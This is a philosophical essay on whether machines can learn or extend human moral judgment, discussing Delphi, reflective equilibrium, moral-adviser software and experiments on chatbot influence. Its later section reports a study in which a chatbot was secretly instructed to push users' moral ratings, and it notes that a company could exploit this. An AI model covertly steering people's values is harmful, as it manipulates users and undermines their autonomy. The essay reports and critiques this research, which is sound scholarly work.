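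The argument against programmed machines is the weaker of the two. Facts and a ranking together do support a conclusion about what to do, because the ranking is an evaluative premise. The remaining objection is that the programmer may have picked the ranking arbitrarily.

Machines that learn can escape Hume's gap in a similar way. A learner given the training example "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" could store it as a fact about somebody's opinion, which implies no moral verdict, or adopt it as a rule. The rule, together with the fact that a lawnmower is at least as loud as a blender, implies that mowing at 5am is rude too, and the rule is the moral premise of that inference. Hume's gap limits only which arguments can justify a conclusion, so it leaves open how a brain or a network can come to produce one.

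People also learn morality from what others do and say. Boyles mentions that learning machines may need an education like a child's, but he does not consider whether his objection also applies to children. If learning from facts about other people made a moral view empty, Ana's views would be empty too.

This reply shows that a moral view can be genuine even if its owner picked it up from other people. It doesn't show that the view is correct, since a child in a slaveholding family would have learned that slavery was acceptable. Children can also turn what they learn against their teachers. A girl whose parents taught her that promises are binding may notice that they break their promises to her, and complain. A network trained to match the parents' verdicts would instead be rewarded for learning an exception for parents, because its training counts every disagreement with them as an error.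 (A large language model might well produce the girl's complaint, since it has read the complaints of many other children.)

So Boyles's objection holds against any person or machine that treats agreement with other people's verdicts as proof that a verdict is right, which means it does not separate machines from people.

### What Delphi learned

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, the best-known attempt to learn morality from ordinary people's judgments. They started with a language model already trained on common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples assembled from five existing datasets (Jiang, Hwang et al., *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

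| Dataset | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Good and bad ways to pursue a goal in a short story | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of acts, ranked by how acceptable they are | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts, labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut cases of right and wrong | 20,948 |

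The collection is less varied than its size suggests. About 87% of it comes from Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Jiang and colleagues turned these rules into nearly five times as many examples by rephrasing statements as questions, adding context and reversing verdicts.

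Delphi's reported accuracy on new examples is 92.8%. Panels of three online workers found 91.2% of its free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers plausible, and the reported accuracy equals the average of these two figures. This standard is lenient, because a judge can find an answer plausible that they would not have given themselves. When Delphi had to label acts as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, it matched the human labels 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for a program that always gave the most common label.

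Delphi was good at adjusting to context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It scored 88.7% on 259 situations that the researchers built up detail by detail. The best score for GPT-3, a general language model of the time, was 75.4%.

Delphi's failures began as soon as the public could try it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from the website, and that a disclaimer appeared there within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

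The team also measured some of these faults in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. Hume's gap may explain part of that fall, because the first wording can be read as a report of how the world treats poor people.

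In this test, Jiang and colleagues assumed that everyone has all the rights and counted every rejection as evidence of bias. They needed that assumption because, if the annotators shared a prejudice, an accurate model of them would reproduce it, and nothing in their answers would show that it was a mistake.

### The weight of an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no improvement in accuracy could make a system like Delphi safe. They object to treating the average opinion as the correct one. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close. But somebody can check an ox's weight on a scale, and Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. As an example of a common opinion that is wrong, they cite prejudice against Roma people, which most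 of the population shares in some parts of Europe.

The comparison with guessing an ox's weight is a problem for Delphi even if there are moral facts. Suppose each guesser is typically wrong by 40 kg, in a random direction. The average of 100 guesses will typically be wrong by 40/√100 = 4 kg. But if the ox is standing on a small mound, so that everyone also overestimates by 30 kg, the average will be about 30 kg too high no matter how many people guess. Averaging reduces the errors people make independently, but not the ones they share. Most of Delphi's annotators were white, educated Americans, so averaging their judgments would not remove any prejudices they shared.

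Talat and colleagues also reject the description of Delphi as a model of what people think. They hold that a machine that issues moral verdicts tells people what they ought to do, whatever its makers intended. This seems right about Delphi, which printed "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our annotators would call this wrong". But it doesn't hold for every such model. A program that gave the second answer, with percentages, would report opinions as a poll does, and Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of judgments might be useful for that.

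Their last complaint is that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. Ana's friend can ask her why she broke her promise, and dispute her answer. But Delphi's verdict on a new case combines the work of thousands of people, none of whom has considered that case or has to defend the result. Talat and colleagues argue that moral views improve when people dispute them, as happened with slavery, and that automated verdicts prevent such disputes.

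### How Delphi's makers answered

Jiang and colleagues moved some way towards their critics. In an early version of the Delphi paper, quoted by Talat and colleagues, they called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to complex real situations. The revised version, which the philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote, gives theory a definite role. It follows John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgments of cases. By 1971 Rawls had added that principles of justice should sometimes overrule those judgments. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the first half of this programme, and that drawing conclusions about how people ought to act would need further arguments.

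In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of American participants, and say that it "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide". They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor should give people moral advice.

They also tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race and gender, had annotators correct the answers, and trained the model on the results. The share of human-rights statements that the model rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second, Delphi Hybrid, splits a case such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's label for each. It adds labels from ten rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did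 3.7% better than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The small loss on the Norm Bank is not necessarily a flaw, since a program that corrected its annotators' mistakes would also match them less often.

Calling Delphi descriptive answers the charge that its developers claimed moral authority for it, but the description doesn't fit everything they did with it. In one experiment they used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, and other researchers have used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful acts. These uses treat a prediction of how American annotators would judge an act as the standard of good conduct. That may be better than no standard, but researchers who use Delphi this way should have to justify the choice.

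### Revising principles and judgments together

Rawls's two-sided method is the model for what Awad and colleagues call computational reflective equilibrium. It has five steps:

1. Write the moral principles in a form that a computer can apply, such as logic, a formula or code.
2. Measure the intuitions of experts and the public about particular cases, using representative samples.
3. Run the principles on test cases, real and invented, and find where the results conflict with the intuitions.
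4. Change or abandon one or the other.
5. Repeat, because removing one conflict may create another.

Awad and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating kidney transplants that gives priority to patients in better general health. Checking who gets the transplants would show that this seemingly reasonable rule puts poorer patients at a disadvantage. They tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure, often because they are poor.

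Some invented numbers show what revising the rule might involve. There are 100 transplants for 200 patients, half of them poor. Sixty of the richer patients and 40 of the poorer ones are in good health, so these 100 people get the kidneys. This conflicts with a widespread intuition that income should not affect anyone's chances. The designers could respond in at least three ways:

- **Keep the rule.** Healthier patients may get more years from a kidney, so the designers could decide that a 60–40 split is a regrettable side effect. The intuition gives way.
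- **Narrow the rule.** Perhaps 5 of the richer patients and 20 of the poorer ones failed the health test because of conditions that make no difference to a transplant. If the rule ignores those conditions, 65 richer and 60 poorer patients qualify, and a lottery among them gives an average split of 52 to 48.
- **Divide the kidneys equally.** Ten kidneys then go to less healthy poor patients instead of healthy richer ones. If every condition in the health test does matter, so that a transplant lasts 12 years in a healthy patient and 8 in a less healthy one, this costs 40 years of working kidneys.

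Narrowing the rule looks best here, because it removes most of the disparity without worsening medical outcomes. The designers did not have to specify at the start that "health" meant health relevant to the transplant. The conflict revealed this distinction, which the first principle had missed, and this is the strongest case for the method. The method helps less with the remaining four-point gap. The designers could close it without worsening medical outcomes by reserving 50 kidneys for each group, but a poorer patient who qualified would then have an 83% chance of receiving a kidney, compared with 77% for an equally healthy richer patient. Further measurement cannot settle whether equal shares for the two groups matter more than equal chances for equally healthy patients.

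Unlike Delphi's training, reflective equilibrium also avoids Hume's gap, because its inputs include moral principles. But once a survey has turned intuitions into percentages, they are facts about people, and they can count against a principle only if someone has decided that public opinion deserves weight.

### Public opinion as a tie-breaker

Kidney exchanges exist because many patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. Suppose Jana's donor could give to either Ivo or Karl, and Ivo's donor and Karl's donor could each give to Jana. Jana can swap with Ivo or Karl, but not both, because her donor can give only one kidney. Either swap produces two transplants, so an algorithm that maximises the number of transplants could select either.

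Freedman and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to choose in such cases. As Awad and colleagues describe the approach, researchers first ask people which features of a patient should count, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race. They then show people many pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and estimate how much weight each feature carries. The algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants and uses the weights only to break ties.

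One simple way to turn such choices into weights is to assume that

chance of choosing Ivo over Karl = *w*(Ivo) / (*w*(Ivo) + *w*(Karl))

If 75% of people choose Ivo, his weight is three times Karl's. Jana receives a kidney either way, so the algorithm picks the swap that includes Ivo.

Because the public only breaks ties, its preferences can never reduce the number of transplants. But they can still be harsh on individuals, because the tie-break turns a moderate preference into an absolute rule. A quarter of the public would have chosen Karl, yet patients like him will lose every tie with patients like Ivo. A lottery that gave Karl a 25% chance would reflect the survey more accurately. The case for a lottery is stronger if some of the people who chose Ivo would have chosen Karl on another day.

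### Who decides what gives way?

Experts and the public sometimes disagree outright. In 2016 Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which ruled that a car must not take the ages of potential victims into account, although surveys had found that people would usually save the young before the old. The commission could decide the question because it had the authority to do so. Measuring the disagreement more precisely would not have resolved it.

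As a compromise, Awad and colleagues suggest following what the public would think if it were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. For example, few people know how unpleasant it is to be on dialysis while waiting for a kidney, and telling them might change their priorities. Correcting ignorance of this kind is fairly uncontroversial. Correcting bias is more controversial, because researchers have to take a side on what counts as bias. Someone who thinks the young should come first may be biased against old people, or may have noticed that old people have already had more of their lives.

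Even choosing whom to ask involves a moral decision. Boyles draws on Seth Baum, who separates three questions: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Children, future people and animals have something at stake in moral decisions, but surveys rarely include them. Awad and colleagues admit that researchers in their field mostly come from rich Western countries, and that the initial choice of participants and moral conflicts may shape all the work that follows. They suggest voting theory and public deliberation as possible remedies, but largely leave open who decides.

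Agreement between principles and judgments does not prove that they are right, either. The designers of the kidney rule could remove the conflict between health and equality by giving up on equality, and their principles and judgments would then fully agree. For a public service, it seems reasonable to require at least that a named body makes the decision, publishes what it gave up and why, and hears appeals from the patients who are worse off as a result. This would address much of Talat and colleagues' complaint about accountability, but it would not make the decision correct.

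### What would count as a moral mistake?

Whether a machine's verdict can be mistaken, and what makes it so, depends partly on what moral judgments are. Three philosophical views differ on this.

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society. Expressivists hold that moral claims primarily express attitudes rather than describe anything, so that calling an act wrong expresses something like disapproval.

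| Program's verdict | Realist | Relativist | Expressivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against Roma people is okay, in a town where most residents agree | A mistake if discrimination is wrong, however many people approve | Correct by the town's standards, unless the town's deeper principles condemn it | To call the verdict mistaken is to reject the attitude it conveys |
| It is normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many consider this unclean | A mistake if people ought to respect such customs | A mistake by the local standards | To call the verdict mistaken is to side with those who would take offence |

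Delphi actually gave the second verdict. Relativists have the simplest explanation of its error, which is that the program applied American standards to India. The first case is harder for them because they have to say which standards count. The residents may hate their Roma neighbours and also believe that everyone deserves equal treatment, in which case the popular verdict is wrong by their own standards.

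An expressivist who disapproves of discrimination can disapprove of it even in places where everyone accepts it, and can call the program's verdict mistaken on that basis. But machines pose a particular difficulty for expressivists. If a program has no attitudes, its output "It's wrong" expresses none, and is a moral judgment only in the sense that a recorded apology is an apology. The attitude open to criticism may instead be that of the developer who chose to publish the output.

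None of this affects a program that only predicts what people will say. If it predicts that the residents will condemn discrimination but they approve of it, the prediction is false on all three views. That is why Jiang and colleagues can say that their method is useful whether or not objective moral truths exist. They add that if such truths exist, the method may converge on them by refining common sense, as science refined ordinary perception. But a larger survey cannot reveal an error that everyone shares, as scientific instruments could for perception.

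## When does a machine extend human moral decision making?

Howard and Muntean hold that their model both implements human moral decision making and extends it. These aims seem to conflict. A machine that gives our verdict in every case adds no new verdicts. If it sometimes gives a different verdict, it does not reproduce our decision making in those cases, and someone has to show that the difference is an improvement.

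An exact copy of an ability can extend it in one sense while adding nothing in another. A camera that records exactly what an eye would see is of little use for looking at things in plain view, but it is very useful inside a blocked drain, where no eye can get. The table gives a condition for each of the three senses of "extend" from the start of the discussion, and for a fourth, in which the machine becomes part of a person's own thinking.

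| What the machine extends | Condition | Is an exact copy of our decisions enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The range of cases | It gives our verdict on cases that we have no time or opportunity to judge | Yes |
| The quality of decisions | Decisions improve by some standard other than agreement with our past decisions | No, except that it can remove slips |
| The kinds of decider | Something that isn't human makes the decision | No, because the machine must also be a moral agent |
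| A person's own thinking | It does part of the work of her thinking, as a part of her brain might | No, because this depends on how she uses it |

### More cases

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compares computer simulation with scientific instruments. Computational methods have expanded what scientists can do with mathematics, just as instruments have given them access to more of the world. Humphreys concludes that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard of correctness. For example, when a telescope shows two stars where the eye sees one, an astronomer believes the telescope.

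The simplest way a machine could extend moral decision making is by making it faster. Suppose a charity receives 5,000 requests for emergency help in one night, and its caseworker needs three minutes to judge each, or 250 hours in all. A program that reproduced her verdicts would extend her judgment to all 5,000 by morning. Muntean and Howard expect their model to go beyond its training set in this sense, by responding to a new situation in a way that fits the old ones.

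Often, though, more than one rule fits a person's past choices. Suppose two programs both match every choice Ana has made between helping a stranger and keeping people waiting. One minimises the total harm, and the other prevents the worst harm to any one person. At most three people have been waiting for her, so the two rules have always agreed. Now suppose a full train could stop for a dizzy passenger, which would delay 2,000 people. If his harm counts as 10 and each delay as 0.01, three delays add up to 0.03, but 2,000 add up to 20. The first program keeps the train moving and the second stops it. If Ana has a settled view about this case, one program extends her judgment and the other misrepresents it. If she has none, whoever chose between the programs made a new moral decision, and it would be misleading to call it hers.

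*Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) describes a similar dispute among philosophers of science about instruments. Scientific realists hold that we see cells through a microscope. Bas van Fraassen holds that a microscope only produces new images for us to look at, and that we can suspend judgment about whether they show real objects. He compares these images to rainbows, which people can point at and photograph even though there is no arch in the sky.

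Someone could take van Fraassen's attitude to a moral program and treat its verdict on the train as a new fact about the program that reveals nothing about what is right. The usual reply for microscopes is less convincing for moral programs. A biologist can check a microscope on objects just large enough to see without it, then compare it with instruments that work on different principles. People can check a moral program on cases where they are confident of the answer, but the train example shows that success on those cases may reveal little about a case with a different structure.

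### Better decisions

Awad and colleagues note that research on human sight led to programs that both matched and extended what the mind can do. One of their examples is a program that tells malignant skin cancers from benign ones. A biopsy can prove such a program right when a doctor was wrong. No comparable test exists for moral verdicts, so anyone who claims that a machine improves on human moral decisions has to say by what standard.

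The least controversial standard for moral decisions is the person's own. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists three ways people fall short of it. They lack information, as when a shopper who cares about hens can't tell which eggs really are free range. They misapply their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort a committed egalitarian's judgments. And they sometimes judge correctly but fail to act, because they are weak-willed, angry or hungry.

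A copy of someone's decisions would reproduce most of these failings. It could improve consistency a little by always giving the person's usual answer. But that would remove her second thoughts along with her slips, and if her usual answer was prejudiced, the copy would repeat it every time.

### New kinds of decider

If two nurses would always make the same decisions, employing both adds no new verdicts, but it lets a hospital staff two wards. A machine would extend Ana's moral decision making in the same way, by adding another decider, if it implemented that decision making, but not if it only predicted what she would decide.

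Whether such deciders already exist depends on what moral agency requires. Formosa and Ryan set a low standard in *Making Moral Machines*, where they count a machine as an artificial moral agent if it takes in its surroundings, makes ethical judgments without a person's input at the time, and acts on them in new situations. Their example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest because that maximises happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version now, but leave open whether anyone should. The car would not be a moral agent by Gudmunsen's standard, which requires autonomy and responsiveness to moral reasons.

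Formosa and Ryan distinguish machines that handle moral problems in one domain from those that handle them generally. This distinction matters for extending human moral decision making because the car adds a decision maker only for crashes. If it encountered the man on the kerb, it would classify him only as a pedestrian to avoid.

### Thinking outside the head

A machine might also extend moral decision making by becoming part of how a person thinks, even if it makes no decisions itself. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the body. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out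 whether the shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out by imagining the turn.

They derive the parity principle from such cases. It holds that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

Their best-known example applies this to belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the museum, finds "53rd Street" and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They point to four features of the case:

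1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as debatable.

Suppose Ana keeps a list of her promises on her phone, checks it before she makes any plan and believes what she reads there. The list has all four features. If the argument about Otto succeeds, the phone holds some of Ana's beliefs about what she owes people, and those beliefs help to produce her moral decisions. The phone then extends her moral decision making, but it extends only the memory she uses, not her weighing of one duty against another.

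A moral adviser that tells her to stay on the kerb is a harder case. She could carry it everywhere, consult it before every difficult choice and accept its answers without hesitation, which would satisfy the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth, because she has never considered the verdict before. Clark and Chalmers also allow that another person can hold part of someone's mind, given a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. For example, a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals might be partly in his waiter's head.

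Trust and ready access are not enough to make a decision one's own, because moral deference can involve both. A cult member who gives away her savings on her leader's instructions may trust him completely and be able to consult him at any time. The waiter differs from the leader because he remembers preferences that the customer formed himself.

Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he accepts its contents automatically, but accepting a moral verdict automatically seems more like a reason to deny that the decision is one's own. One explanation is that a person may have to answer for a moral decision. "I wrote it down" is a good reply when Otto's companion asks why he thinks the museum is on 53rd Street, but "the app told me to" is not a good reply when Ana's friend asks why she broke her promise.

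But this explanation excludes too much if it disqualifies every verdict that a person can't justify. Most of the people Mikhail questioned about trolley cases struggled to explain their answers, yet the answers were still their own. By the parity principle, a process that Ana can't inspect should not be excluded from her moral decision making merely because it runs on a phone instead of in her brain.

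It seems more promising to ask what would change the verdict. Ana's intuition about the kerb is tied to the rest of her mind, so it would shift if she came to care less about promises or learned that the man was an actor. An all-purpose chatbot's verdict need not respond to her values at all, but it might change overnight because a company had released a new version. Clark and Chalmers ask, but do not answer, whether Otto believes what someone else has slipped into his notebook. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Ana's adviser had become part of her moral thinking, a company that changed the adviser's values without telling her would be doing something close to tampering with her mind.

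When Ana acts on a verdict she can't assess, she has decided to rely on the adviser. That may be sensible if she has good evidence that its advice is sound. But the decision to stay is hers only if the verdict depends on what she values and she could overturn it on reflection.

### An adviser and a questioner

The adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose comes closer to meeting this condition than a general chatbot does, because it works from the user's own principles. They base it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean, while Giubilini and Savulescu want software that approximates it for practical purposes. Unlike Firth's observer, which gives everyone the same verdict, the adviser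 gives verdicts that depend on the user's principles. For example, its verdict might be that if alleviating animal suffering is among your principles, you ought to eat at one restaurant rather than another.

Many people could not state their principles if asked. The adviser would therefore question them about particular situations, work out rules that fit their answers and store those rules for later. It could then rank several options by how well each fits the rules. Friends or partners could also share their values with it, so that someone booking a table would be reminded that her partner is vegetarian.

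In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would question the user's reasons and point out mistakes of fact and logic, but leave the conclusion to the user.

Suppose Ana has each of them on her phone when she reaches the kerb at ten to twelve. The adviser has information that she values both promises and people in need. It finds that the daughter is 25 minutes away. Ana's friend shares his plans with it, so it also finds that he has hired the van until three. It ranks "stay, and phone him now" first, "find someone else to sit with the man" second and "go" last. The exchange takes a few seconds, and Ana could not have worked out by reflection how long he had the van.

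The Socratic assistant asks Ana what her friend would say if he could see the man. It asks whether she would mind if a stranger left her own father in that state to be on time for a house move. Ana concludes that her friend would release her from the promise, and stays. She can now explain her decision to her friend in her own terms. But the questions have taken several minutes, and someone in more danger than this man might not have been able to wait that long.

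The adviser and the Socratic assistant also treat a bad principle differently. Suppose Ana has told the adviser that drunk people deserve no help, and the man smells of beer. The adviser applies her principle and tells her to leave without helping, which makes her more consistent but her conduct worse. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the advice depends on the user's principles because they want to respect the user's autonomy. A Socratic assistant would ask Ana why being drunk should matter and whether she is sure the man is drunk. This also respects her autonomy, but by treating her principles as open to argument.

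However, the choice of questions also influences the decision. Asking Ana how lonely the man must feel will steer her towards staying, and asking how her friend will manage the sofa by himself will steer her away from it. The assistant's designer chooses the questions, and a user may find a leading question harder to resist than an explicit recommendation because the conclusion feels like her own.

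The two proposals differ only in degree, since the adviser also asks questions. A sensible design might look up facts when the user has to decide quickly and ask hard questions later, when the user has time to think.

### What advice does to people

Experiments show that people's moral judgments follow a machine's advice quite easily. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer changed with the wording of the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed each participant one of them with either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. They told half the participants that the advice came from a chatbot and the other half that it came from "a moral advisor".

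The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the footbridge dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the footbridge dilemma again in a second experiment with 1,269 people, and deleted the supporting argument from half of the answers (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The table gives the share of people in each experiment who thought it right to push the stranger.

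| Advice | Told to push | Told not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "moral advisor" | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| First experiment, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Second experiment, "moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Second experiment, "moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
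| Second experiment, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken these very large effects, and people found the same text more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. If they are right, the participants used the machine's verdict to stop thinking about the dilemma, rather than using its reasons to extend their moral thinking.

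The first experiment recruited 1,851 people but used the answers of only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who paid less attention might have been less affected. No group made judgments without advice, so the results measure the difference between opposite recommendations, not the effect of either one. Both experiments used ChatGPT's answers from December 2022, but by the time of the 2025 paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side.

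In the first experiment, 80% of participants said that they would have judged the same way without the advice. Krügel and colleagues infer that people underestimate its influence. The 80% alone does not prove this, because if advice changed the minds of 20% of each group, in opposite directions, the groups could differ by as much as 40 points, more than the 38-point gap for ChatGPT on the footbridge dilemma. Better evidence is how participants thought they would have judged without the advice. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers, but their answers differed according to the advice, in most comparisons by about as much as their actual judgments did.

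Later studies suggest limits to this influence. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies of 1,925 people in total that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, but affected decisions driven by negative emotions less. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended partly on whether it matched their existing beliefs, so an AI adviser would have the least effect on the people who most needed correcting.

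*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, compared robot advisers with human ones after a long period of working together. The robots changed people's choices as effectively as the humans did, but people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard a different recommendation. This is encouraging for a remedy proposed by Krügel and colleagues, teaching users to ask a chatbot for opposing arguments.

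*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating of an act was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

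| Ratings of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes on the scale were about one and a quarter points towards strictness and about half a point towards leniency, or 1.58 and 0.83 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.8 standard deviations large.

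Regression to the mean could also explain the result. People's ratings vary, and someone who happens to give an unusually low rating once will probably give a higher one next time, whatever anyone tells her. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. The steady average for the other four acts doesn't rule it out, since high and low first ratings there would drift in opposite directions and cancel. A fair comparison would use only those control acts that began with equally extreme ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded this drift, but with 26 people in the strict condition, the result needs a larger replication.

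They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because the participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

If the effect is real, a chatbot's influence over moral judgment is not evidence that it extends moral decision making in the sense of producing better decisions. The chatbot used a number to choose which way to push a person's view, regardless of whether the view was right, and people moved in either direction. A company could use such a chatbot to make its users more lenient about the company's own practices.

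People's approval of the advice is not much better evidence. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants rated GPT-4's ethical advice as expert quality. The share of dilemmas in which they preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% after they saw how good it was, and was 53.7% when the source was undisclosed. These figures measure which advice people like, and participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiments also found contradictory advice fairly plausible.

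An adviser also depends on the user to describe the case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four models stayed fairly stable when superficial details of a story changed, but varied a lot with the narrator's point of view. If Ana and her friend each described the broken promise to the same adviser to settle their quarrel, it might support them both, and they could end up further apart.

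### Losing the skill

Even consistently good advice might do harm over time. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of "moral deskilling". People acquire moral skill through practice, as they do a craft, so a technology that takes over the practice may leave them dependent on it. Awad and colleagues also mention the danger that people who rely too much on moral AI may not develop their own moral reasoning.

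An adviser that weakens a person's own judgment can still improve her decisions overall if she consults it often enough. In an invented example, Ana decides well in 80% of cases on her own, and an adviser decides well in 90%. After some years of relying on it, her unaided rate drops to 60%. If she consults it in 95% of cases, her overall rate is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5%, which is better than before. If she consults it in half of them, her overall rate is 75%, which is worse, and she needs to consult it in two thirds of cases to break even.

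How often she consults the adviser depends on her own skill, because she will only ask about the man on the kerb if she notices him and sees that he may need help. An adviser that waits for questions can't replace this skill, and if her skill fades from lack of use, she will ask less often without knowing it. She also needs skill to catch the adviser's errors. If she can spot half of them, she and the adviser together decide well in 95% of cases, which is better than either does alone, and deskilling would remove that benefit first.

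The case for using machines to aid moral decisions starts from the mistakes people make without them. Awad and colleagues point out that moral problems involve fairness, honesty, merit and many other factors besides harm, that people overlook some of these factors or get confused by how they interact, and that dislike of a group or fear in battle can overwhelm their judgment. People who decide without aid keep their moral skills in practice, but their mistakes sometimes harm others who don't share that benefit, such as a patient whom a tired triage officer wrongly turns away.

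Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan respond by reviewing nine arguments against artificial moral agents and seven in favour. They answer the objection that people will never agree on one ethical theory by arguing that people agree on many cases without one. Every plausible theory forbids killing for fun, and medicine and the laws of war already have principles that most practitioners accept. They also think that machines will inevitably need moral skills as they enter more of social life. Awad and colleagues rightly find that kind of argument unconvincing, since something can be inevitable without being good.

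Formosa and Ryan accept that people who treat humanlike robots as slaves might get used to treating other people badly, and they count this as an indirect moral reason against treating robots that way. This argument bears more directly on skill, because if habits formed with machines carry over to people, the habit of asking for a verdict before looking closely at the person involved might carry over too.

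Formosa and Ryan want to stop arguing for or against such machines in general and ask which kinds are appropriate, in what settings and for what purposes. These narrower questions make it easier to assess Vallor's worry about losing moral skills. An app that identifies free-range eggs only takes over a search for facts that few shoppers were ever good at, while a program that judges every refusal of treatment replaces a skill that doctors will need when the program fails.

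A design that makes the user do some of the work might prevent part of the loss of skill. Toon mentions that people remember a memory aid better when they make it up themselves than when someone gives it to them. If the same is true of moral reasons, the Socratic assistant would preserve more skill than an adviser that delivers verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving one group of trainee doctors verdicts and another group questions for a year, then comparing how both handle new cases without the software. They would need a third group that received neither, since a year on the wards itself teaches people a good deal.
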